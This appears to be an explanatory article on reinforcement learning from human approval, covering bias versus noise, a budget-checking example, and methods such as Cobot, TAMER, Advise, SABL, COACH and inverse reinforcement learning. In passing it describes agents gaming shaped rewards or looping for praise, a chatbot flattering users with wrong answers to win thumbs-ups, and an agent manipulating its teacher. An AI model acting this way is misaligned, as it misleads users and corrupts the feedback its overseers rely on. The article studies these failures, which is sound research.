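# Learning from human approval when the true reward cannot be observed

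## The agent sees approval, not the reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Chess and Atari games have a built-in score, but there is none for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen, so developers have turned to people's reactions, such as praise, ratings, choices between two answers, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. The best-known methods of this kind are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they played a large part in making language models, the programs behind chatbots, do what people ask. People's reactions are imperfect evidence of how good an answer was, and a program that learns only from them has no other measure to check them against.

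### The set-up

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state and takes an action, and then the state changes. The state includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is usually random, giving each possible action a probability. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, an action is a reply, and the policy is the language model, because it makes some replies more likely than others.

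A reward function R gives a number, R(s, a), for taking action a in state s. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the standard formal version, a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

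R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the exchange ends after one chatbot reply, only the first term remains, and the best policy picks the reply with the highest reward.

All of this assumes that somebody can supply R.

### Why nobody writes the reward down

One example from Kaufmann and colleagues is a robot that helps around the house. Its designer could reward only the finished job, but the agent would learn little from such a rare signal. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which usually accompany success but have no value in themselves. Some agents have learned to collect these rewards without ever finishing the task, and others have quit a game early to avoid later penalties. Better learning algorithms do not solve this problem. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that even a slight mistake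 in the written reward may be enough for a very good algorithm to find an intricate solution far from what the designer meant.

Part of the difficulty is that users understand their own goals only implicitly, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Someone can recognise a well-written email without being able to list what makes it well written. They proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the agent on it, which separates what to achieve from how to achieve it.

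The plan rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption seems right, but judging can be easier than producing and still be hard. A person who could not fill in a tax return may find it easier to judge one, and still judge it wrongly.

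Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist for tasks where people judge by taste and judge inconsistently. If two readers disagree about a poem, it is not clear that either is wrong. Calling approval mistaken makes most sense when there is a fact the evaluator can get wrong, or at least a standard they would accept on reflection.

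Tasks at the other end can be checked by a machine. Metz and colleagues give the example of mathematical calculation, where an automatic check can establish whether the answer is right, and people are more useful for comments on the intermediate steps. Unit tests do a similar job for software. A unit test is a short program that runs code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the correct one. A confident explanation or a compliment to the user does not change the result.

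A unit test is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Code can pass every test and fail on an input nobody thought to include, and an agent in training may find code that works only on the tested inputs. A programmer who discovers the gap can add a test, but there is no comparable fix when a user likes being agreed with.

### The forms feedback takes

Feedback is any human reaction that a developer uses for training, and approval is favourable feedback, whether or not the thing approved of is any good. The person who gives it, or a program standing in for that person, is the evaluator. The main forms are these:

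- A scalar rating puts a number on one piece of behaviour, such as four stars out of five.
- Binary feedback allows only two values, as with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.
- A comparison asks which of two answers is better, and developers commonly turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores.
- A correction replaces what the agent did with something better, as when a user rewrites a sentence or pushes a robot's arm to one side.
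- A facial reaction, such as a grimace at a badly cleaned table, may carry no intention to teach, and software has to translate it into a number.
- Silence can count as agreement when the person was free to object and did not.

These forms differ in consistency. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons and rankings of observed behaviour to be the most consistent, because the evaluator has a reference and few options to choose from. Kaufmann and colleagues also consider comparisons more consistent than absolute ratings, though each comparison carries little information.

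Consistent feedback can still be biased, as when an evaluator always picks the longer answer. Metz and colleagues note that people tend to give more positive ratings than negative ones, and that they favour answers that are long or sound expert. To measure such a bias, a developer needs reference items whose true value is already known, and there are none if human feedback is the only source of reward.

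### Noise and systematic bias

Write R* for the latent reward, which is how good an action really is by the standard that matters. The agent never observes it. It observes feedback, F, and a simple way to relate the two is

F = R* + b + ε

where b is systematic bias and ε is noise. (The Social MDP, a formal model from Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, has the same sum with a separate bias for each evaluator.)

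Noise is error that varies from one rating to the next for no consistent reason, such as a misclick or a rushed judgment. It averages out as ratings accumulate. Bias shifts ratings in the same direction whenever evaluators see the same kind of answer, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

This distinction is an old one in measurement science. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable ...". If a kitchen scale reads 50 grams heavy, weighing the same flour a thousand times gives a very precise average that is still 50 grams too high. Anyone who knows about the error can subtract it, and the JCGM's definition allows for this correction, but only when the error is known. The JCGM defines random error relative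 to the average of infinitely many repeated measurements. Similarly, averaging infinitely many ratings would give the agent exactly R* + b, not R*.

Bias does harm when evaluators are more generous to some answers than to others, because this can change the ranking the agent acts on. If evaluators rate every answer half a point too high, the ranking stays the same.

### Two answers and a thumbs-up button

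Suppose many users each show a chatbot a household budget with an arithmetic mistake and ask whether the budget works. The chatbot can give a correct answer that points out the mistake, or an agreeable wrong answer that says the budget looks fine. The correct answer has a latent reward of 1, and the agreeable one has a latent reward of 0. Users do not much enjoy hearing about the mistake, so only 60% give the correct answer a thumbs-up, compared with 70% for the agreeable one.

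The agent starts with no knowledge of these rates and has to estimate them from ratings. With n ratings of each answer, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, which is the typical size of the error that chance puts into it, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.7 × 0.3/n)

For n = 100, the standard error is about 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. The true gap of ten points is only about one and a half standard errors. A typical sample would give a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in favour of the correct answer to 23 points in favour of the agreeable one. In about 7% of such samples, the correct answer would come out ahead by chance.

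For n = 10,000 the standard error falls to about 0.67 points, so the gap is fifteen standard errors wide. An agent that picks the answer with the higher observed rate will almost certainly pick the wrong one, and the difference will be significant by any ordinary statistical test. Less data would have served the users better, because with a single rating of each answer and a coin toss to settle ties, the agent would choose correctly 45% of the time.

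If the two rates are swapped, 70% of users approve of the correct answer and 60% approve of the agreeable one. The standard errors are the same as before, but sampling error can now lead the agent to the wrong answer instead of the right one. More data therefore helps, as people hope it will. The agent chooses the correct answer 55% of the time with one rating of each, about 93% with 100 of each, and almost always with 10,000 of each.

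It would be a mistake to think that the swapped case is free of bias. Count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, and the bias is the approval rate minus the latent reward:

| Case | Answer | Latent reward | Thumbs-up rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Original | Agreeable, wrong | 0 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Swapped | Correct | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Swapped | Agreeable, wrong | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

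In both cases evaluators underrate the correct answer and overrate the wrong one. With the original rates, the two biases differ by 1.1, which exceeds the difference of 1 in latent reward, so the wrong answer gets more approval. With the rates swapped, the biases differ by 0.9 and the correct answer stays ahead. More data helps the agent choose correctly if the difference in bias is smaller than the difference in latent reward, and hurts if it is larger.

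The agent cannot tell from the log of ratings which side that is, because unbiased evaluators could produce the same 60% and 70% if the agreeable answer really were slightly better. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this kind for an observer who sees only a user's choices. If the user misperceives outcomes in a fixed way, some unbiased user in a different environment would make choices with exactly the same probabilities, so watching for longer would not help the observer tell them apart. The proof does not extend to confirmation bias, where the misperception depends on what the user already believes, and it is an open question whether passive observation could detect that bias.

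Survey statisticians have found the same problem in real data. Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calculated that stated voting preferences for Trump from some 2.3 million Americans gave an estimate with about the same mean squared error as a true random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, overstated uptake by 37% on average, against 14% for a survey with a median sample of 2,700. The bias in these cases comes largely from who answers. An optional thumbs-up button has the same weakness because only some users press it, and any bias in their ratings adds to the problem.

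### Earning approval, predicting it and deserving it

The budget example distinguishes three aims that people often confuse when they discuss such systems. An agent that aims to earn approval chooses the action with the highest expected feedback. An agent that aims to predict approval tries to forecast the feedback as accurately as possible. An agent that aims to serve the latent reward chooses the action with the highest R*, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

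Suppose users ask an agent to check a budget that contains a mistake. An agent that maximizes approval tells every user that the budget looks fine, which gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time but earns a latent reward of 0. An agent that maximizes the latent reward points out the mistake and gets a thumbs-up only 60% of the time. A reward model is a learned function that predicts human feedback and then supplies the training signal. If it gives 0.7 for the agreeable answer and 0.6 for the correct one, it predicts the average ratings exactly, but an agent trained on it will learn to give the wrong answer.

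So when a reward model becomes more accurate, the developer learns only that its predictions have improved. If the share of thumbs-up rises from 60% to 70%, the agent has become better at earning approval, but in this example the latent reward falls from 1 to 0.

Predicting approval does no harm by itself, and it can even help. Someone who knew the two biases could subtract them from the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 and recover the true values of 1 and 0. A forecast that nobody acts on also has no effect on the evaluator. But an agent that tries to earn approval may change the evaluator, since that is one way to get better ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. For example, a chatbot could raise its approval rate by persuading users not to care about arithmetic, without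 improving their budgets.

Earning approval and serving the latent reward are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same action. When the two rates are swapped, an agent with either aim points out the mistake, so a developer could not tell from that one answer which aim the agent had.

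## Agents trained by live praise and punishment, 2000–2020

Between 2000 and 2020, researchers trained simple agents on small tasks by having people watch and give praise or punishment as the agents acted. The researchers had to decide what a single reward from a person means. Their answer changed several times, usually because people did not use the reward button the way the algorithm required.

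### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "comfort" to act out what they feel. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public space, and learned from whoever was present. From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

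Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic from sports or politics (in four ways), start a "roll call" (in two ways), comment on the room's mood, or introduce two users to each other. A roll call is a local word game in which someone announces a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky" and others join in if they agree.

Users could train Cobot explicitly with the verbs "reward" and "punish". Isbell and colleagues also counted some verbs that users already typed for fun, such as "hug" and "spank", as implicit signals with a smaller numerical weight. Cobot credited any signal to its most recent chosen action. This caused some errors, because users were sometimes rewarding it instead for answering a question or chatting when spoken to.

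Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate value function, a learned estimate of how much reward an action will bring in the long run, although pooling everyone's feedback into one would have been simpler. Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies it had learned for the users in the room. They had three reasons for this design. First, people in LambdaMOO clearly wanted different things. Second, learning had to be fast because users who saw no effect would stop giving feedback, and a single learner would have been slowed by having to represent the presence or absence of some 250 people. Third, they expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want those few to decide how Cobot treated everyone else. One user, User M, later supplied 594 of the 3,171 feedback signals.

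The method worked for users who trained Cobot heavily. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose them with probability 0.99. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for User S chose those with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards roll calls when User M walked in, and back when User M left. For most users Cobot learned almost nothing, because 218 of the 254 gave 20 or fewer feedback signals.

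Even so, the average reward per action fell over the five months. In reinforcement learning, that would usually mean the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues gave two other explanations. One was that LambdaMOO users valued novelty and got bored, so an action that delighted them at first could later irritate them. The other was that satisfied users stopped responding. Users M and S both gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked, and the decline also appeared when the researchers added up rewards and punishments without regard to sign. That total would not have fallen if these users had become displeased and switched to punishing Cobot.

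So a falling average could mean that users were bored or that they were content, and Cobot's reward signal did not distinguish the two.

### How people use a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested the assumption that people give rewards the way an algorithm needs them. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use them, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Trainers could use the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked alone afterwards. All but one trainer succeeded.

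Many trainers used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Sophie's algorithm, a standard one called Q-learning, treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened, so it credited these hints to Sophie's last action.

On average, 69.8% of trainers' rewards were also positive. Sophie's improvement does not fully explain this, since most trainers already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when she was still performing poorly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have been trying to encourage her. Another possibility was that they gave up on punishment because she did not visibly react to it.

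The researchers expected feedback to tail off, as it had with Cobot. Instead it increased over the first three quarters of training, apparently because trainers noticed that their rewards were working. The two results are compatible because Sophie's trainers had a cake to finish and money that depended on it, while Cobot's users could leave once they had what they wanted.

### Looping for praise

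Cobot and Sophie both treated a person's reward as ordinary reward, to be added up over time and maximised. This can go wrong, as a small example shows.

Suppose a trainer is teaching a virtual dog to walk two squares to a door. Each step towards the door earns +1, each step away earns nothing, and the session ends at the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there gives a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping forward, back, forward again and so on forever gives

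1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

A dog that maximises its return will therefore never go through the door. Although the trainer has praised only good steps, the dog has learned to undo them so that it can be praised for taking them again.

Punishing the backward steps can break the loop, but in this example the punishment must be at least 0.71 times as large as the praise. A trainer who prefers to encourage, as most of Sophie's trainers did, could easily punish too lightly.

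Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into such loops in *Policy Shaping* (2013) when they added simulated human feedback to the score of two small video games, a technique called reward shaping. When the feedback was sparse or sometimes wrong, Pac-Man shuttled between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached. In Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road, they could avoid endless loops only by cutting each piece of praise to 1 point, compared with 500 for a successful crossing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues call these loops "positive reward cycles" in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and note that earlier studies with human feedback had often produced them.

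### TAMER: predict the signal and act on it now

The loop in the dog example disappears if the agent looks only one step ahead. At each square a forward step is worth +1 and a backward step 0, so the dog goes forward and reaches the door. (In this example looping pays only if the discount factor is above about 0.62, and looking one step ahead amounts to a discount factor of 0.)

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) describe an agent that learns a model of its trainer's rewards and, in each state, takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Learning the model is an ordinary prediction problem, with past actions as the inputs and the trainer's signals as the answers.

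Most tasks need some planning, but the agent can ignore future praise because the trainer has already done that planning. Someone who praises a chess move is praising where it will lead, so an agent that also adds up the praise for later moves counts the same consequences twice. This depends on an attentive trainer who can foresee those consequences.

People take a moment to react, so when the agent makes many decisions a second, TAMER spreads each signal over the actions that preceded it by roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

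Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris with human trainers. By its third game the agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that taught themselves from the game's score. This difference in learning speed is little evidence of which kind of agent would eventually play better. Training was also short. In the instructions for a later version of the experiment, Knox and Stone told people to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009).

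TAMER is close to a pure example of an agent that aims to earn approval, because it plays a bad move if the trainer likes that move.

### Advise: praise as evidence that an action is right

Griffith and colleagues' method, Advise, treats human feedback as a label instead of a quantity. Each label marks an action as "right" or "wrong" and is correct with probability C. The agent uses the labels to work out which action is best, not as rewards to maximize.

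Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the labels err independently and the action was as likely as not to be the best one beforehand, the probability that it is the best one is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C = 0.8 and there are two net approvals, the numerator is 0.8² = 0.64 and the other term in the denominator is 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. One net approval gives 80% and three give about 98%. Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals matters, so twelve approvals and ten disapprovals also give about 94%. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 50% however many arrive.

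Advise also assumes that each state has only one best action, so approval of one action counts against the others. The agent multiplies the action probabilities it infers from the person's feedback by those it learns from the game's score. Unlike a TAMER agent, it therefore has a second source of information that can outweigh that feedback.

Griffith and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a program that knew the best action in every state. The program labeled an action with probability L, and the label was correct with probability C. The games were a 5 × 5 Pac-Man board with one ghost and a 4 × 4 Frogger board with two cars. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result of learning without feedback. With constant, perfect feedback, their method, Advise, scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping. In a more realistic case, with feedback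 on half of the actions and 80% of it correct, Advise scored higher than reward shaping in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

Advise had its clearest advantage when feedback was barely better than chance. When the probability that a label was correct, C, was 0.55, the rival methods sometimes did far worse than an agent with no feedback, while Advise stayed close to that baseline or above it because its formula gives unreliable labels little weight. However, Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it lost most of the benefit of the feedback.

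The formula handles noise well but not systematic bias. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors occur between what the person means and what the agent receives. In the household budget example, users did not know which answer was right. The agreeable wrong answer was approved by 70% of them and the correct one by 60%. After 100 ratings of each, the wrong answer would typically have a net score of 40 and the correct one 20. With C set to 0.8, Advise would give odds of 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, in favour of the wrong answer.

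Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested how consistently people rate a robot's behavior. They had 90 crowdworkers judge 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. Those who could answer only "good" or "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips on average. Those who rated from 0 to 10 repeated their exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time.

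Two independent labels that are each correct with probability C agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², so 76.3% agreement would correspond to a C of about 0.86. This estimate is generous because a worker who misjudges a clip the same way twice also counts as consistent. In the good-or-bad group, a typical worker's answers also differed significantly from those of 58% of the others, so a single C for all workers is a crude fit.

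### What silence means

All the methods so far learn from signals that people send, but people often stay silent. Cobot treated silence as a reward of zero. If a user praises an action once and then watches it ten more times without comment, the average reward for that action falls towards zero, although the user may be satisfied. TAMER and Advise learn nothing about the person's wishes from silence.

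Dog trainers often give a treat for a correct response and do nothing after a mistake, so for their dogs no response indicates a mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied whether people train software the same way. Volunteers taught an on-screen dog to run towards the side from which a rat was coming. In 125 training sessions the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and usually ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both. In 6 sessions the trainer relied mainly on punishment, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded at all.

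These proportions are partly due to recruitment, since Loftin and colleagues had advertised for participants in dog-training communities. Among paid crowdworkers who trained the same dog, 151 sessions were balanced and only 25 relied mainly on reward.

Their model has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

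- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the action was correct, and
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it was wrong.

With ε = 0.05, the strategies look like this:

| Trainer's strategy | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly reward | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly punishment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |

If a trainer is as likely to reward a correct action as to punish a wrong one, silence gives no information about whether an action was correct. A trainer who mostly rewards is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a correct one, and the ratio is reversed for a trainer who mostly punishes.

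Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, while I-SABL infers it. Once explicit feedback has established the right action in some situations, the I-SABL agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations.

They tested both on real people. In the first study, 71 users finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task, the right response to all twelve places a rat could appear, in 53% of sessions. Two methods that turned feedback into numbers and averaged them, one modelled on Cobot and the other on TAMER, did so in 19% and 17%. SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and so ignored silence. Its advantage must therefore have come from other differences, chiefly that it treated feedback as evidence instead of as a quantity.

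The second study, which 26 users finished, does provide evidence about silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Many of these users had experience with dogs and tended to withhold punishment, the situation I-SABL was designed for.

A further test with simulated trainers measured how misreading silence affected learning. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible routines the trainer wanted on a 15 × 15 grid. This setup borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. With a trainer who mostly rewarded, I-SABL needed about 69 steps on average, while SABL, which again assumed a balanced trainer, needed about 153. When SABL wrongly assumed a trainer who mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it interpreted silence as approval when the trainer meant disapproval.

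The simulated trainers never changed their strategy, but some of the real ones did. One participant rewarded every correct move at first and later only some of them at random, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Another allowed mistakes at first and began to punish them once the dog had "learned". With the numbers in the table, one reward from a trainer who mostly rewards multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 19, and each silence divides them by about 6, so two silences are enough to cancel the reward. If the trainer has gone quiet, as Cobot's users did, because the dog now acts correctly, the silences will lead the agent to reject the correct action.

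Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such changes.

### COACH: praise relative to what the agent usually does

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people judge a software agent's behaviour against its past performance, much as a teacher may praise a beginner for playing a simple tune without stopping but criticise an advanced student for the same performance. Crowdworkers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The researchers told them that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

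The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to +50. The first step of that third round was always the same step from the same square, but workers who had seen a bad dog gave it an average of +9.8, those who had seen an alright dog −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog −10.8.

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that feedback depends only on the situation and the action. So an Advise agent that started out performing badly would take praise for an acceptable route as evidence that the route was the best one.

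MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a dog can take a bad, alright or good route, worth 0, 5 and 10. If it always takes the bad route, V is 0 and the alright route has an advantage of +5. If it always takes the good route, V is 10 and the same alright route has an advantage of −5.

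Reading praise as a measure of advantage also explains why satisfied users fell silent. A dog that takes the good route half the time and the bad route otherwise has V = 5, so the good route has an advantage of 5. When it takes the good route nine times in ten, V rises to 9 and the advantage falls to 1. When it always takes the good route, the advantage is 0, so the user has no reason to praise it.

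After each signal, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes the action just taken more likely if the signal was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the signal's size. The policy does not change without a signal, so learned behaviour does not fade when the trainer stops giving feedback. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. This is a strong condition because the trainer cannot see the agent's policy and must guess it from the agent's actions.

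MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose a movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed at the two that the trainer built from smaller parts.

They also traced how TAMER forgot what it had been taught. They trained the robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. It then drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying still, so the single small reward in effect acted as a punishment, lowering its estimate for staying below its estimate for moving.

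The trainer in these trials was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH is built for. The trials show that COACH can work on a real robot, but an outsider might have trained it less well. The crowdworker experiment is better evidence that feedback depends on what the agent has been doing, but it does not show that people's ratings match the advantage in size, which the convergence result requires.

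### Trainers who praise the second-best action

People also praise second-best actions because they don't know which action is best. In poker, a poor play sometimes wins a large pot, and someone watching may well applaud it. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, built a model in which praise becomes less likely the further an action is from the one the trainer prefers:

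P(praise) = μ₊ · exp(−(a − a*)²/2σ²)

The preferred action is a*, μ₊ is the chance of praise for that action, and σ sets how quickly praise becomes less likely with distance from a*. (Loftin and colleagues instead used μ₊ for a chance of staying silent.) A similar formula makes punishment more likely with distance, and the trainer is silent the rest of the time. With μ₊ = 0.9 and σ = 1, a trainer praises the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55%, and an action two steps away 12%.

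Under the new model, one piece of praise does less to distinguish the best action from nearby ones. In the model of Loftin and colleagues, with an error rate of 10%, praise is nine times as likely for the correct action as for a wrong one. In the new model, with the numbers above, it is only about 1.6 times as likely for the best action as for its neighbour, so the agent should keep trying nearby actions for longer before it settles on one. The algorithm, ABLUF, jointly estimates the trainer's preferred actions and σ from the history of feedback.

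He and colleagues ran two experiments with 40 people each. In one, people trained a virtual dog to catch rats that appeared at partly random points, so that even a well-placed dog sometimes missed. ABLUF needed fewer steps than I-SABL, caught more rats per step and ended closer to the best policy. In the other, students taught a lamp how bright they wanted it for reading, watching videos and talking, with ten levels to choose from:

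| Method | Average steps per situation |
|---|---|
| ABLUF | 6.0 |
| Students set the level themselves | 7.9 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 |
| UCB, a standard trial-and-error method | 14.7 |

The students reached a light level they liked in fewer steps by reacting to ABLUF's choices than by choosing levels themselves. He and colleagues observed that people who chose directly tended to overshoot, for example by going from too bright to very dark, and then had to work their way back.

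The model works only if actions lie on a scale, so that one can be near another. Brightness levels lie on such a scale, but it is harder to say how far apart two paragraphs of advice are.

He and colleagues also tested ABLUF with simulated trainers who did not follow the model and whose chances of giving praise and punishment were randomly generated. ABLUF still beat its rivals. They required only that the best action in each situation be the most likely to receive praise and the least likely to receive punishment. ABLUF tolerates trainers who often approve of worse actions, provided that they approve of the best one more often. They call this condition mild because of how they define the best action. It is mild for a lamp, since the right brightness is whatever the user finds comfortable. The household budget breaks the condition, because the wrong answer there gets the most praise.

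### Learning from faces

Pressing a reward button takes effort, but people frown at a robot vacuum cleaner without being asked. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn from such reactions. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Nobody told the viewers to teach the taxi, but their pay depended on its earnings, which gave them a reason to care how it did.

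A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and an emoji reaction to a chatbot's reply can be just as ambiguous. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank the events from the viewers' faces, but only one did significantly better than chance. Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the points from facial movements and head motion. In live sessions, ten new viewers did nothing but watch while the taxi inferred from the network's predictions which events were good and adjusted its driving. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions, though random driving is a weak baseline.

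The network could learn what a grimace meant because the researchers knew the true score of every training event and had paid the viewers so that their interests matched that score. The network also carried over to some extent to a second task, in which a robot arm sorted cans for recycling. The researchers had set the points there too, so they could check the network's ranking of the robot's attempts against the correct one.

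## Inferring a hidden reward from what people do and say, 2000–2026

Cui and colleagues knew the true score of every event, but usually nobody does. The agent must then infer the reward from people's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people act on what they want. Much of the research since 2000 has examined which assumptions are enough and what goes wrong when they are false.

### Working backwards from behaviour

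Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell reversed the problem by starting with the behaviour of someone who acts optimally and looking for the reward function that the behaviour maximizes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) suggests that recordings of human drivers could show how much more they care about pedestrians than about stop signs.

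Ng and Russell began with a test of whether a reward fits. Let R list the reward of each state, and label the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here Pₐ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the return the expert can expect from each state. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to a better state than the expert's action does.

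A cat can choose at every step between the kitchen, with reward k, and the bedroom, with reward b. It always chooses the kitchen. Its return from the kitchen is k/(1 − γ), and its return from the bedroom is b + γk/(1 − γ). The difference is k − b, so the condition for its choice to be optimal reduces to k ≥ b.

Watching this cat for longer would reveal nothing more. A cat that strongly prefers the kitchen behaves exactly like one that only slightly prefers it. A cat that doesn't care at all (k = b) might also behave this way, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

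Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed tie-breaking rules. One was to prefer rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, within a fixed limit on the size of the rewards. Another was to prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. These rules let a computer find an answer efficiently, but they do not ensure that the answer is correct. For example, using the wide-margin rule would lead us to infer that the cat strongly likes the kitchen, whether or not it does.

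### People who usually choose well

Occasional mistakes make behaviour more informative. If someone sometimes picks the worse option, the frequency is a clue to how much worse they think it is. The usual model of such a person is noisily rational choice:

P(choice) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming only that the person settles for options that are good enough on average.

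*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward cannot explain all behaviour under the noisily rational model. A noisily rational person with a constant reward would have no reason to favour any action over another.

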